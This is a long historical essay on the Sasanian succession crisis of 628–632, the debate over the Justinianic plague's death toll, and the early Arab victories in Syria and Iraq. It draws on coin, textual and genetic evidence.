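The nobles turned next to Khosrow's daughters, including Boran. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *BŌRĀN* gives two versions of who governed for her. Al-Tabari says her chief minister was Fosfarrokh, who had planned the murder of Shahrbaraz, while pseudo-Sebeos names Farrokh-Hormozd, the most powerful lord of the north-west. Boran sent the head of the Persian church to Heraclius to settle the disputes left over from the war, so her government could still conduct diplomacy.

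Historians disagree about the order in which the sisters Boran and Azarmidokht reigned. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Boran & Azarmiduxt*, a cousin named Shapur drove Boran out in 630, then lost the throne to Azarmidokht, whom a rival group of nobles supported. Some historians think Boran then reigned a second time.

Azarmidokht told her subjects that she would rule as her father had and would shed the blood of anyone who rebelled. Farrokh-Hormozd asked to marry her. Al-Tabari writes that she did not dare refuse, invited him to her private rooms and had him killed. His son Rostam took Ctesiphon in revenge and blinded and killed her.

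By then others had claimed the throne. Shahrbaraz's former soldiers at Nisibis, on the Byzantine frontier, proclaimed Hormozd V. Another prince had survived Kavad's killings by hiding near Nisibis, in a place called the Stone Fortress. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ḴOSROW IV* says Zaduya, chief of the palace servants, brought him back to Ctesiphon. Meanwhile, nobles in Fars, the dynasty's homeland in southern Iran, crowned Yazdegerd in a fire temple.

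### Coins and mints

Chroniclers writing long afterwards tried to put these rulers in a single order of succession. Sasanian silver coins help check their accounts because they carry the ruler's name, the year of the reign and an abbreviation for the mint. If a city struck coins in someone's name, that person's supporters probably controlled it that year.

Mints from Iraq to eastern Iran struck coins for Ardashir III. Numismatists can estimate how much silver they coined by counting dies, the engraved stamps that mint workers replaced as they wore out. For Ardashir's second year, they have identified 33 front dies from a mint that was probably in the capital, 25 from Yazd, 25 from a mint in Kerman, and 17 from Darabgerd in Fars. So the Persian government still worked across a wide area in 629–630, more than a year after Khosrow's death and with a child on the throne.

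Coins struck after Ardashir's murder show that the empire was divided. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *ḴOSROW III* lists four mints for that claimant: Kerman, Susa, Istakhr and one whose coins carry the letters WYHC. These mints suggest that he held Kerman, Fars and Khuzestan, the plain east of lower Iraq. That fits al-Tabari's statement that he lived at Ahvaz, in Khuzestan. Azarmidokht's few surviving coins all come from WYHC, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica. The same mint therefore struck coins for both rivals, so the city probably changed hands. Scholars have proposed at least three locations for WYHC, none of them certain.

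Azarmidokht put the portrait of her father, Khosrow II, on her coins, with her own name (Daryaee 2014, *The last ruling woman of Ērānšahr*). The nobles had killed him as a failure two years earlier, but she evidently thought his memory would win her support.

The coins can also mislead. One unusual coin of Hormozd V has a back copied from a coin of Khosrow II, including the mint's name, so it is poor evidence that Hormozd held the city where that mint was. The dates on coins can make reigns look longer than they were. Boran's coins are dated to three regnal years, but the first and last were incomplete, and she reigned for at most eighteen months.

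### Why no ruler lasted

Between 628 and 632, nobody had both an army and a good claim to the Persian throne. Persians expected their king to be a Sasanian, and Kavad had killed almost every adult man who qualified. The remaining candidates were a small boy, two women, and princes who were young, obscure or in hiding. None of them had commanded an army, so each depended on a general or a group of nobles, who could change sides. Shahrbaraz had an experienced army but no royal blood, and the nobles killed him within weeks of his taking the throne.

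The soldiers' loyalties made this worse. Shahrbaraz's men had campaigned under him for years, far from the court, and after his death they chose a king of their own. Pseudo-Sebeos writes that the army was still divided into three when Yazdegerd came to the throne, with one force in Persia and the east, another in Iraq and a third in the north-west. *The End of the Ērānšahar*, a chapter on theories of the collapse, traces part of the trouble to the reforms of the sixth-century kings Kavad I and Khosrow I, which made the empire richer and stronger but also increased the power of generals at the king's expense.

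But the dynasty had recovered from such crises before. In 484 the Hephthalites, a people from Central Asia, killed King Peroz in battle, and court factions fought over the succession for twelve years. In 590 the general Bahram Chobin took the throne, although he was not a Sasanian. Both times an adult prince eventually regained power with troops borrowed from a neighbour. In 628 hardly any adult princes were left, and the Byzantine emperor, who might have lent troops, preferred Shahrbaraz.

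Kavad's decision to kill his brothers therefore mattered a great deal, and neither plague nor poverty forced him to do it. Defeat in the war explains the coup, but the succession later failed in large part because of chance and Kavad's fear of his relatives.

### Pourshariati's broken alliance

Pourshariati thinks the causes were much older. In *Decline and Fall of the Sasanian Empire* (2008), she argues that the empire had always been a confederacy between the Sasanian dynasty and great noble families, rather than the centralised monarchy that most historians describe. These families were descended from the nobility of the Parthian Empire, which the Sasanians had overthrown in 224. They had their own lands in the north and east and supplied many of the empire's soldiers and generals. In return, the kings left them in control of their regions.

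On this view, the alliance was already failing in 590, when Bahram Chobin, a member of one of the Parthian families, rebelled. Khosrow II then ruled more and more autocratically, and the families turned on him. The struggles after 628 were a war between the great houses, in which the Sasanian princes and princesses were little more than figureheads. Farrokh-Hormozd and Rostam belonged to the Ispahbudhan, so their quarrel with Azarmidokht is one of Pourshariati's best examples.

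According to Lucas's (2021) review of her book, Pourshariati also dates the Arab conquest of Iraq earlier, to 628–632, when the Persians were still dealing with the aftermath of the Byzantine war. Where the Arabic accounts name Persian rulers of those years, such as Boran, but date the fighting to 633 or later, she trusts the names more than the dates. If she is right, the Arabs attacked when Persia had no settled government and its best troops had only just returned from the west, or had not yet returned.

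Critics have attacked both parts of the argument. Melvin cites Henning Börm, who finds that the Sasanian kings had an effective administration and controlled their nobles at least as successfully as Roman emperors did. Richard Payne questions the assumption that kings and nobles were natural enemies. Rezakhani complains that Pourshariati gives the aristocracy too much credit for events, on much thinner evidence than historians of Rome have. Khosrosani, in *A Critique of the Book Decline and Fall of the Sasanian Empire*, says that Pourshariati accepts some stories uncritically and neglects the effects of the last war with Byzantium.

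Another difficulty with the new chronology, Lucas observes, is that it depends mainly on Arabic sources, which are late and often contradictory. Hoyland infers early tribal raids from the same names, and those raids would also explain why Boran appears in the stories, without any need to redate the whole conquest.

Pourshariati's argument is stronger for the years after Khosrow's fall, when great families clearly did make and remove rulers. But these families had served the dynasty for four centuries, through several lost wars, so their independence cannot by itself explain why the system failed in 628. The killing of the princes and the long absence of the armies were new.

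### Rezakhani on centre and periphery

Rezakhani's explanation begins with the empire's shift to the west. After the defeat of 484, the Sasanians lost control of much of the east for at least eighty years and developed their western lands instead. They founded towns in Iraq and Khuzestan, settled captives from Syria there and extended farming. Officials surveyed the land and began to tax the area under cultivation rather than assessing each harvest, which let the treasury plan a yearly budget. Iraq produced far more revenue than any other region, so by 600 the empire depended on a province at its western edge.

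Khosrow's conquests would have placed Iraq in the middle of an empire that stretched to Egypt. But Rezakhani, in *The Arab Conquests and Sasanian Iran (Part 2)*, argues that "the domain had simply outgrown the administration". The Persians sent plunder back to Ctesiphon but did not build a lasting government in the conquered provinces. When the dynasty destroyed itself, it left Iraq, Syria and Egypt without effective central control. The Arabs took over and kept the existing officials at work.

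Rezakhani argues, against the exhaustion thesis, that the Persian army and treasury were still strong in 628. Khosrow claimed at his trial to have filled the treasury for the army's benefit, Heraclius was careful not to advance on Ctesiphon, and Shahrbaraz kept an army in Syria for two years after Khosrow's death. Rezakhani also doubts that general weakness explains the breakdown, since Byzantium was weakened too but kept its capital and dynasty.

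Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Khosrow was defending himself against a charge of misusing money, and his speech survives only in a later literary version. Even if the treasury was full in February 628, we do not know how much was left after Kavad, Shahrbaraz and the others paid their supporters. Shahrbaraz certainly had an army, but he used it to kill the king, so its strength did not help the monarchy.

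Rezakhani also thinks it safe to assume that the Sasanians lost control of much of their territory as soon as Khosrow died. Ardashir's coins are hard to reconcile with this, at least in Iran. In Syria, Kaegi's evidence for a Byzantine paymaster and friendly Arab chiefs in about 631 makes a complete power vacuum unlikely. Rezakhani's argument is strongest for Iraq between 630 and 632, when Ctesiphon passed from one claimant to another.

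### Floods and taxes in Iraq

Farming in lower Iraq depended on canals and dykes that needed constant repair. According to al-Baladhuri, the Tigris and Euphrates once rose higher than anyone had seen and broke through the dykes. Khosrow went to the breaches himself, piled up money to pay the workers, and crucified forty of the dyke-builders in one day, but he could not stop the water. The flood covered several districts and enlarged the great marshes of southern Iraq.

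Historians usually place this flood in about 628, because al-Baladhuri dates it to the sixth or seventh year of the Muslim calendar, between May 627 and April 629. The date is a little suspicious because the Tigris normally floods in spring, and Khosrow was dead before the spring of 628. Either the flood came earlier or someone added Khosrow to the story. Al-Baladhuri also says that Muhammad sent an envoy to Khosrow that year. In Muslim tradition, Khosrow tore up the envoy's letter, so a disaster in the same year would have looked like a punishment.

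Khosrosani says the most serious fault in Pourshariati's book is that it neglects the damage to Iraq's irrigation. This damage must have reduced the harvest in the flooded districts, and a government that changed hands every few months was badly placed to organise repairs. But al-Baladhuri blames much of the permanent damage on the Arab invasion. He writes that while the Persians were busy fighting, dykes burst with nobody to attend to them, and the local landowners could not close the gaps. Some of the damage was therefore a result of the conquest and cannot have caused it.

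The surviving tax figures are too few to show how much revenue the state lost. Al-Tabari puts the revenue of the whole empire in 607–608 at the equivalent of 600 million silver dirhams, but there is no comparable total for the years after 628. According to al-Baladhuri, Iraq alone paid 100 million dirhams a year under the caliph Umar, but only 40 million by about 700. If these numbers are roughly right, Iraq was still a very rich province after the flood and the conquest, and its worst decline came later.

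The Persian kings' main problem in 630–632 was therefore probably access to tax revenue. Whoever held Ctesiphon collected the taxes from Iraq, so a claimant in Fars or at Nisibis had to manage without them.

### The Lakhmids and Dhu Qar

Iraq had also been without its Arab client kingdom since about 602, when Khosrow removed the last Lakhmid king, al-Nu'man. Al-Tabari says that Khosrow first replaced him with Iyas ibn Qabisa, an Arab from another tribe, alongside a Persian official, and later appointed a Persian governor. The frontier was still defended, but the Lakhmids had spent generations making alliances among the tribes and paying their chiefs, and an appointed governor could not easily take over those relationships.

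This led to the fight at Dhu Qar. In the traditional account, al-Nu'man had left his weapons with the Shayban, a tribe on the edge of the desert. Khosrow demanded the weapons, the Shayban refused, and he sent Persian troops and allied Arabs to punish them. One of the allied tribes, the Iyad, had secretly agreed with the Shayban to run away during the battle, and the Persian side lost. Later tellers probably embellished the story, but the desertion would show that Persia now had to rely on Arabs who had little reason to fight for it.

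The same tribe, the Shayban, was prominent in the later raids. Al-Muthanna ibn Haritha, who led some of the first attacks on Iraq, belonged to it. Rezakhani suggests that men like him may have served Persia as mercenaries in Syria and been left without a commander when the war ended. This is possible, but he cites no direct textual evidence for it.

The end of the Lakhmid client kingdom was probably not a main cause of the collapse. For more than twenty years after 602, Khosrow kept most of his best troops in Byzantine territory, and no Arab army tried to conquer Iraq. The kingdom's absence became dangerous after 628, when the government in Ctesiphon might not respond to a frontier raid at all. By then, the tribes closest to Iraq had also learned that they could beat a Persian force.

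### Recovery under Yazdegerd

By 632 or 633 most of the rival claimants had disappeared and Yazdegerd was the recognised king. Shahrbaraz's old troops at Nisibis opposed him at first, but Shahbazi presumes that Yazdegerd's supporters overcame them. Rostam, who had killed a Sasanian queen to avenge his father, went on to command Yazdegerd's army at Qadisiyya. His family, the most powerful of the Parthian families, was fighting for the dynasty again, which suggests that the alliance between the Parthian families and the dynasty had not broken down for good.

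How much Yazdegerd controlled is less certain. Rezakhani thinks that he lived in Fars and that his authority barely reached Iraq. He points out that al-Tabari describes the coronation at Istakhr but says little about how Yazdegerd came to hold the capital. Yet other stories in the Arabic tradition have the king at Ctesiphon before the battle of Qadisiyya, receiving Muslim envoys and ordering Rostam to march. The conversations are surely invented, but the writers had no obvious reason to place him in the wrong city.

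Yazdegerd could call on a wide territory even after he lost Iraq. Rezakhani writes that the king appealed to all his subjects for help and gathered a large army, which the Arabs defeated at Nihawand in 642. They then needed more than seventy years to conquer the remaining Sasanian lands. Men and regional loyalties had evidently survived both the war with Byzantium and the civil war.

The Sasanian monarchy was therefore at its weakest between Ardashir's murder in 630 and Yazdegerd's accession in 632. If the main Arab invasion began in 636, as Hoyland believes, it came after the worst of the crisis, when Persia had one king and could raise an army for him. But Yazdegerd was young and owed his throne to the nobles, and there were no experienced princes to replace him.

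## How much did plague weaken the two empires?

Bubonic plague had been returning to the Near East for more than ninety years by the time the Arab armies arrived. Some historians think it had killed so many taxpayers and potential soldiers that neither empire fully recovered. Others think it devastated particular towns but left most places much as they were.

### The outbreaks between 541 and 639

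The first written reports of the pandemic come from Pelusium, a port at the eastern edge of the Nile delta, in 541. Plague soon reached Constantinople, where eyewitnesses described thousands of deaths a day, as Lee Mordechai and Merle Eisenberg (2020) write on the Environment & Society Portal. It was in Gaul by 543 and reportedly in Ireland by 544, according to Gavi's *How to gauge a plague*. Procopius wrote that it struck Persia too. Historians count about seventeen further waves up to about 750. That end date is partly a convention, since the disease seems to have continued afterwards, as Eisenberg and Mordechai note in *The Justinianic Plague: an interdisciplinary review* (2019).

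Two outbreaks occurred close in time to the conquests. The plague of Sheroe (Kavad II's personal name) hit Iraq and the rest of the western Sasanian Empire in about 627–628 and killed Kavad himself. Some accounts put the dead in Ctesiphon alone at more than 100,000, but nobody at the time could have counted them. A mint probably located in the capital was busy again by 629–630, and Iraq was still paying heavy taxes under the caliph Umar. The epidemic may still have been terrible, but these facts make it unlikely that the region was ruined.

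Modern historians have suggested that Persian soldiers brought this plague home from Byzantine territory. But Shahrbaraz's troops did not agree to leave the western provinces until July 629, more than a year after the outbreak began, so any soldiers who carried it must have come home earlier, perhaps after the failed attack on Constantinople in 626.

The plague of Emmaus struck Syria in about 638–639. Emmaus (Amwas in Arabic) lay between Jerusalem and the coast and was the Arab army's main camp in Palestine. Syria had a nine-month drought at about the same time, and hunger may have made people less able to resist infection. Sayf ibn Umar, an eighth-century historian, described an outbreak in January and February 638 that eased and then returned, killing more people. The disease also reached Iraq and Egypt before it subsided in about October 639.

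Muslim tradition puts the deaths among the soldiers and their families at 20,000 to 25,000, and many Syrian Christians also died. Arabic writers paid more attention to this plague than to any other before the Black Death, but they were mostly interested in whether a believer may flee from plague. Their accounts contradict one another, and historians agree that nobody can now reconstruct in detail what happened.

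### The case for mass death

White and Mordechai (2020), in *Modeling the Justinianic Plague*, define maximalists as those who think plague killed a quarter to half of the Eastern Roman Empire's population, or 15 to 100 million people, within a few years. The upper figure cannot refer to the empire alone, because the empire would then have needed 200 million inhabitants. Kyle Harper's *The Fate of Rome* (2017) is the best-known recent maximalist book. Mordechai and Eisenberg cite it for the view that up to half the region's people died, or 15 to 25 million.

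A review of past catastrophes, *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, reports a lower estimate, that plague killed 20% of the Byzantine Empire's population, or about 5.6 million people, in 541–544. The estimate applies a historian's death rate for Constantinople to the whole empire. This method is weak because Constantinople was the most populous city in western Eurasia, and plague may have spread quite differently in a mountain village. The same review gives 33–50% for 541–600, which includes several later waves.

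Maximalists think deaths on this scale weakened the state because fewer workers meant smaller harvests and less trade, which left the government with less tax revenue to spend on the army. Surviving workers may have done rather well, since employers had to compete for them and wages rose. Higher wages would have offset some of the harm to ordinary households, but not to the large landowners who paid them.

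### What the texts, laws and coins show

Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019), in *The Justinianic Plague*, tried to check the maximalist claim against as many kinds of evidence as they could find. Mordechai argued when the paper came out that if a third to a half of the Mediterranean population had died in a few years, there should be signs of it. Eisenberg (2021), in *Naturalists, Catastrophic Pandemics, and the End of Rome*, explains that they chose types of evidence that other scholars had already linked to plague. They preferred material they could date to a single year, so that they could compare trends before and after 541.

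To study the texts, they started with an existing catalogue of plague outbreaks, rated each description by whether it gave detailed symptoms, one symptom or none, and counted the words each writer spent on the disease. Most surviving texts did not mention plague, and most writers who did mention it used very few words and described few or no symptoms. Mordechai (2020), in *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?*, adds that there is "hardly any evidence" for the outbreaks of the seventh and early eighth centuries.

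Peter Sarris, a Cambridge historian, objected to the counting. His *New Approaches to the 'Plague of Justinian'* (2021) surveys the texts and the genetic findings and defends the importance of the plague. Informed Comment's *Pandemic History* (2021) reprints the University of Cambridge's summary of his argument. Sarris points out that Procopius interrupted a long military history to describe the plague in Constantinople, and thinks the interruption reveals more than the number of words Procopius used. Writers of other kinds of book had less reason to mention the disease, so a sermon or a treatise on grammar would read much the same however many people had died.

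The lack of seventh-century accounts of plague is even weaker evidence, because so few texts survive from those decades. The outbreaks could have been mild, or severe but not described in any surviving text.

Scholars had also noticed that Justinian issued fewer laws after 542, and blamed the plague for disrupting his government. Mordechai and his colleagues counted the laws year by year and found that the decline had begun a few years before 542. Eisenberg thinks the decline probably reflects the completion of Justinian's legal code, along with which laws happened to survive.

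Sarris agrees that lawmaking later declined, but he looks at the purpose of the laws of 542–545. In March 542 Justinian issued a law meant to support the bankers, which he described as written amid the "encircling presence of death". In 544 he tried to hold down prices and wages, complaining that God's punishment ought to have improved the workers, who had instead "turned to avarice". Sarris takes this as a sign that workers were exploiting a labour shortage.

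The wage law is some of the best evidence for the maximalists, because an emperor would hardly legislate against high wages unless employers were complaining about them. It shows that the first wave caused a serious economic problem, at least where the government was paying attention. But we can't infer from it what share of the population had died or how long the labor shortage lasted.

The two sides also cite different evidence from coins. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Mordechai's team found steady coin circulation and currency values through the outbreak. Sarris emphasises that Justinian's government issued some lightweight gold coins, the first reduction since the currency began in the fourth century. He also points out that it made Constantinople's heavy copper coins lighter at about the time of the banking law. Both can be true, since people could go on using coins in similar numbers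 while the treasury tried to save metal. Plague is a plausible reason for the saving, but Justinian was also paying for wars of reconquest and for construction across the empire.

### Papyri, inscriptions, pollen and burials

Plague first appeared in Egypt, where dry soil has preserved thousands of private and official documents on papyrus. Mordechai's team found that people wrote them in similar quantities before and after 541. Sarris had already argued in 2002 that some of these papyri show how landowners responded to the crisis. As with the laws, the contents of the documents could have changed even if their number did not.

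Scholars had treated both a rise and a fall in the number of inscriptions as evidence of plague, since deaths could create demand for gravestones or leave fewer stonecutters to carve them. Mordechai and his colleagues found neither change, and existing trends continued to the end of the century. Eisenberg criticizes historians for inferring whole epidemics from single inscriptions. The case for a massive outbreak in Sicily depends on one inscription, which nobody can date to the 540s and which does not name plague as the cause of death.

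There is better evidence from Palestine and Arabia, a Roman province mostly in present-day Jordan. Eisenberg and Mordechai's own survey cites a study of dated Greek epitaphs from these provinces, in which sixteen of the dead died in 541, twice as many as in any other year between 300 and 699. Sixteen is a small number, but the year and region fit the literary accounts. Plague probably did cause a burst of deaths there, although we can't calculate a death rate from gravestones without knowing how many people were alive.

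Pollen from lakebeds roughly shows how much land people were farming. The team found no change in cereal pollen and inferred that agriculture continued as before. This finding is hard to reconcile with half the farmers dying everywhere. It fits more easily with a loss of 10 or 20%, because the survivors might have kept most of the good land in use, and scientists can rarely date pollen to an exact decade.

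Farmers in the Negev desert, south of Gaza, grew grapes for export. One group of archaeologists dates the decline of this wine trade to the mid-sixth century and includes plague among several possible causes. Others see no general decline at that time and think the eastern empire's population peaked around 600.

For burials, the team looked at graves that held more than one person. These became more common well before 541, so plague cannot have started the trend. The Black Death, by contrast, did change how people disposed of corpses, according to *Justinianic Plague Not a Landmark Pandemic?*, an announcement from SESYNC, the research centre where Mordechai then worked.

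These findings make it hard to believe that the whole Mediterranean uniformly lost a quarter to a half of its population. The paper's stronger claim, that the effects were "inconsequential", is less well supported, because nobody knows how many people would have had to die before the number of inscriptions or coins changed noticeably. A disease that killed 15% of the population might have produced much the same graphs. Eisenberg himself warns that ancient datasets depend on what happens to survive and on what scholars have put online.

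Mordechai and his colleagues think the damage was local and uneven, because some cities suffered major outbreaks and many did not. That would explain both the alarming accounts from Constantinople and the ordinary records from elsewhere. If they are right, an average for the whole empire may explain little about what happened in one province.

### Ancient DNA and the grave at Jerash

Until the early 2000s, historians identified the disease only from written descriptions of swellings in the groin and armpit. Geneticists can now recover fragments of the bacterium's DNA from the teeth of the dead. Harbeck, Seifert and colleagues reported finding it in sixth-century skeletons (*Yersinia pestis DNA from Skeletal Remains from the 6th Century AD*, 2013), and Keller, Spyrou and colleagues added more genomes (*Ancient Yersinia pestis genomes from across Western Europe reveal early diversification*,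 2019). Several people buried in a rural cemetery at Edix Hill, near Cambridge in England, had died with the disease, so it also reached the countryside. All these finds came from western and central Europe, far from the provinces that the Arabs later conquered.

*Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic* (Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues, 2025) reports plague DNA from Jerash, the ancient Gerasa, in northern Jordan. The city's Roman racetrack went out of use in the fourth century, and potters later set up workshops in the chambers under its seats. In 1993 archaeologists found about 230 skeletons in two of these chambers, some 150 of them adults. The bodies lay directly on broken pottery from the later sixth century. The paper dates the grave to about 550–660.

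The geneticists had access only to a small collection of loose teeth from the burial. They first tested ten samples for proteins, and four contained traces that matched plague. They then sequenced DNA from eight teeth belonging to five people and found the plague bacterium in all five. The Jerash genomes differed from each other by at most about one letter in a million, but from some related ancient strains by more than thirty in a million. Adapa and colleagues conclude that a single strain was responsible and spread quickly.

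That is convincing for the five people whose teeth they sequenced. Many others in the grave probably died in the same outbreak, but we can only infer this from how they were buried. Adapa and colleagues also describe turning such a prominent building into a cemetery as a sign of social breakdown. This seems too strong, because the racetrack had been out of use for over two hundred years and had more recently been a dump for spoiled pots.

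We also cannot infer from the grave what share of Jerash's people died. If plague killed all 230 people buried there, they would be 2.3% of a town of 10,000 or 11.5% of a town of 2,000. Other victims may also lie elsewhere. The date range is too wide to connect the grave with a particular wave, since it begins after the first wave had ended and extends beyond the plague of Emmaus.

A positive test is good evidence that someone had plague when they died. A negative test is much weaker evidence that they didn't, because the DNA often decays. The number of positive tests is therefore a poor guide to the number of deaths, and the Jerash genomes cannot support a high death toll. Mordechai and Eisenberg remark that geneticists had identified fewer than 50 cases from the whole pandemic by mid-2020, against the millions it supposedly killed. But that small count mostly reflects how few skeletons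 have been tested and how badly DNA survives, so it cannot support a low death toll either.

We can't infer the death rate from the bacterium's genes either. *Plagued by the Past, Pressed by the Present*, a review of plague research, reports that *Yersinia pestis* DNA from victims in London in 1348–1350 differs little from modern strains. It concludes that the environment, the carriers of the disease and people's resistance must have been different for the Black Death to kill so many. The same bacterium therefore need not have been as deadly in the sixth century as in the fourteenth, and these conditions could also have varied between Constantinople and a Syrian village.

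Princeton University's *Maybe the first plague wasn't that bad, say researchers* (2019) quotes Hendrik Poinar, a geneticist on Mordechai's team, as saying that the pathogen's presence "does not in itself mean catastrophe". Monica Green, a historian of medicine, has more hope for genetics and thinks family trees of ancient strains can help historians work out where a disease came from, how it travelled and why it struck particular populations. The evidence from Jerash adds to that kind of knowledge by placing plague in a town close to the Arab frontier.

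White and Mordechai tried to model the outbreak in Constantinople mathematically. Eisenberg says the model ruled out some possibilities, but that its results depended on the city's population, density, temperature and rodent numbers, none of which anybody knows.

### How repeated waves add up

The Arab invasions came almost a century after the first wave of plague, which was long enough for a population to grow back. Whether it did depended on how many people the later waves killed. The percentages in the following example are illustrative, not estimates for any real province.

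Start with 100 people. A first wave kills a fraction *a* of them, and the survivors then increase by 0.3% a year. Five more waves arrive at 15-year intervals, each killing a fraction *b*. After 75 years, just after the last of these waves, the population is:

100 × (1 − *a*) × 1.003⁷⁵ × (1 − *b*)⁵

| Years after the first wave | 20% die, no later waves | 20% die, then 5% in each later wave | 2% die, then 1% in each later wave |
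|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 98.0 |
| 15 | 83.7 | 79.5 | 101.5 |
| 30 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 105.1 |
| 45 | 91.5 | 78.5 | 108.8 |
| 60 | 95.8 | 78.0 | 112.7 |
| 75 | 100.2 | 77.5 | 116.7 |

Without later waves, the population recovers from the initial loss of a fifth and returns to 100 after 75 years. With later waves of 5%, it stays just under 80, because it grows by only about 4.6% between waves. Any loss above roughly 4.4% per wave prevents recovery. In the mildest case, the population reaches about 117 by the end, so plague has only slowed its growth.

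The result also depends on the growth rate. At 0.1% a year, a population that lost a fifth of its people in 541 would have recovered to only about 88% of its old size by 634, even if plague never came back.

Even a terrible outbreak in the 540s is not enough for a maximalist to explain the 630s unless the later waves also killed a significant share of the population or population growth was very slow. Historians know least about those later waves and the rate of growth. Procopius and the laws of Justinian describe the first wave, but hardly any evidence from the time survives for the seventh-century outbreaks.

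Colder weather may have slowed growth too. In 2016 Ulf Büntgen and colleagues argued for a cold period from 536 to around 660, called the Late Antique Little Ice Age, although other scholars think it ended around 560. Historians have used the cold to explain poor harvests, a smaller population, lower taxes and weaker states. Eisenberg objects that they have often assumed these links instead of demonstrating them, and the cereal pollen shows no obvious fall in farming. If the cold ended around 560, it was over long before the conquests. If it lasted until 660, the Byzantines rebuilt their position and defeated Persia during it, so it cannot have crippled them. Climate may have made both empires somewhat poorer, but it does not help explain why they lost in the 630s in particular.

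### Plague and the Arab conquests

Plague could have helped the Arabs even without ruining the empires, if it weakened the empires but did not spread among the Arabs. Some historians think the desert protected Arabia from the disease. This is plausible for nomads, who lived in small groups and stored little of the grain that attracts rats. Muslim tradition also describes the plague of Emmaus as the first to strike Muslims, which suggests that Medina had escaped the earlier waves of the 620s and 630s.

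The claim is doubtful for Arabia as a whole. People in the sixth century believed that the plague had started in East Africa or South Arabia, and Sarris thinks it may have reached the Mediterranean through the Red Sea. If so, it probably passed close to Arabian ports. Very few written sources survive from Arabia in this period, so an outbreak in Yemen could easily have gone unrecorded.

Even a real difference in mortality would not have decided the war by numbers alone. By the estimates Kaegi uses, fewer than 1% of Byzantium's people were soldiers, so an empire with a fifth fewer people could still have found 20,000 men for a field army. Plague could have made soldiers harder to pay for, by reducing tax revenue and perhaps raising wages. But that effect would have been gradual, and losing whole provinces to Persia for a decade or more cost the treasury much more, and more recently.

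The outbreaks closest to the conquests also fit poorly with the dates of the main battles. The plague of Emmaus came too late to affect Yarmouk in 636, and it can hardly have affected Qadisiyya, which Hoyland places in the first week of January 638. The plague of Sheroe came eight to ten years before Qadisiyya, and the Persians raised large armies for that battle and for Nihawand in 642. Some modern surveys list more outbreaks in Persia between 634 and 642, but some of these may be the plague of Emmaus spreading into Iraq.

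The Arab army's losses are another test of how much plague mattered. The plague of Emmaus killed Abu Ubayda, the chief commander in Syria, and then his next two successors, Mu'adh ibn Jabal and Yazid ibn Abi Sufyan. It also killed Shurahbil ibn Hasana, one of the commanders sent out at the start of the invasion. According to later accounts, the army had some 24,000 men in Syria in 637 and only 4,000 at its camp at Jabiya in 639. The historian Fred Donner notes that many of the missing may have run away and come back later. The figures are also suspect, as troop numbers usually are in these sources.

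The survivors went on fighting. Amr ibn al-As led them to healthier ground at Jabiya, in the highlands south of Damascus, and invaded Egypt in December 639. Edessa and its neighbours surrendered in 639–640. Umar gave the Syrian command to Yazid's brother Mu'awiya, who later became caliph. The Arabs' recovery does not prove that plague was harmless to armies, because they had already beaten the Byzantine field army and did not have to fight a major battle while they recovered.

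The plague of Sheroe killed one important man, the Persian king Kavad II, and helped to set off four years of civil war. The plague of Emmaus killed four leading commanders within months but hardly interrupted the Arab advance. The difference probably depended on whether the dead leaders could be replaced, much more than on how many people died. The caliph Umar was safe in Medina and could appoint new commanders whom the army would obey, but Kavad had already killed the brothers who might have succeeded him.

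## Why did defeat at Yarmouk and Qadisiyya cost whole provinces?

Persian armies took Syria and Egypt from Byzantium in the 610s and had to give both back ten to fifteen years later. The Arabs took the same provinces in the 630s and 640s and kept them, after only a few large battles. States often recover from a lost battle, but a battle is decisive if the loser cannot raise another field army before the winner takes the towns and taxes that would have paid for it.

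### The first clashes

According to Muslim tradition, the expedition that the Byzantines beat at Mu'ta in September 629 had about 3,000 men. Its three commanders died one after another, and Khalid ibn al-Walid, a recent convert from Mecca, brought the survivors home. The tradition counts only about a dozen dead, which is hard to believe of a battle that killed all three commanders, and some modern historians suspect a heavy defeat. Howard-Johnston thinks the Muslims met a larger force and avoided a full engagement, which would explain the low count. Either way, a Byzantine force that relied heavily on local Arabs stopped a serious raid. But the Byzantines did not pursue the raiders into Arabia, so the Muslims could try again when they had more men.

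Howard-Johnston reconstructs the invasion of early 634 as an advance in two columns. One crossed the Negev towards Gaza, and the other marched up the east side of the Dead Sea, perhaps to draw Byzantine troops away from the coast. A Syriac chronicle reports that after Sergius was defeated at Dathin, the Arabs killed 4,000 villagers and ravaged the whole region. In July the Byzantines, with perhaps 10,000 men, lost again at Ajnadayn, south-west of Jerusalem. East of the Dead Sea, Arabs surprised a Byzantine camp and forced a general named Theodore to flee. Several sources identify him as the emperor's brother. That winter, according to the Arabic tradition, the Byzantines flooded the fields around Beisan, in the Jordan valley, to slow the Arabs, and then lost another battle nearby at Fahl.

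By Christmas 634 Sophronius, the patriarch of Jerusalem, could not make the short journey to Bethlehem because the Arabs held it. Byzantium had lost the Palestinian countryside before its main army arrived. But the defeats of 634 did not decide the war for Syria, because Heraclius could still replace his lost troops. Within two years he sent a much larger army south.

The Persians won the clearest imperial victory of the decade at the battle of the Bridge. In the Arabic accounts, an Arab commander named Abu Ubayd crossed the Euphrates on a bridge of boats and fought with the river behind him. The Persians' elephants terrified the Arab horses, and one trampled Abu Ubayd to death. One of his own men then cut the bridge to stop the others from fleeing, and many of them drowned. Al-Tabari puts the dead at about 4,000 and says the Persians did not follow up their victory because news came of a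 quarrel at Ctesiphon. The Arabs raised more men in Arabia and returned.

### Yarmouk

The oldest evidence for the battle of Yarmouk is a few lines of Syriac on a blank page at the front of a Gospel of Mark, probably written soon after the battle. The writing has faded, and editors have to guess at some of the words. The note records that the Byzantines fled from near Damascus on 10 August, and that some fifty thousand people died on 20 August at Gabitha, or Jabiya, a little north of the Yarmouk river. The year is almost certainly 636.

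The Arabic accounts are much fuller and much later. Al-Baladhuri, in *The Battle Of The Yarmuk (636) and After*, gives Heraclius about 200,000 men and the Muslims 24,000, and says that some 70,000 of the emperor's men died. Christie reproduces the same passage in *An Account of the Muslim Conquest of Syria* and describes this kind of history as episodic and personal. It records who behaved bravely but is little help in working out where the units stood.

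Modern historians have cut down the size of the armies at all the great battles, though not always to the same figure.

| Army | Figures in early writers | Modern estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantines and allies at Yarmouk | 100,000–200,000 | Usually 15,000–40,000 |
| Muslims at Yarmouk | 24,000–40,000 | 15,000–40,000 |
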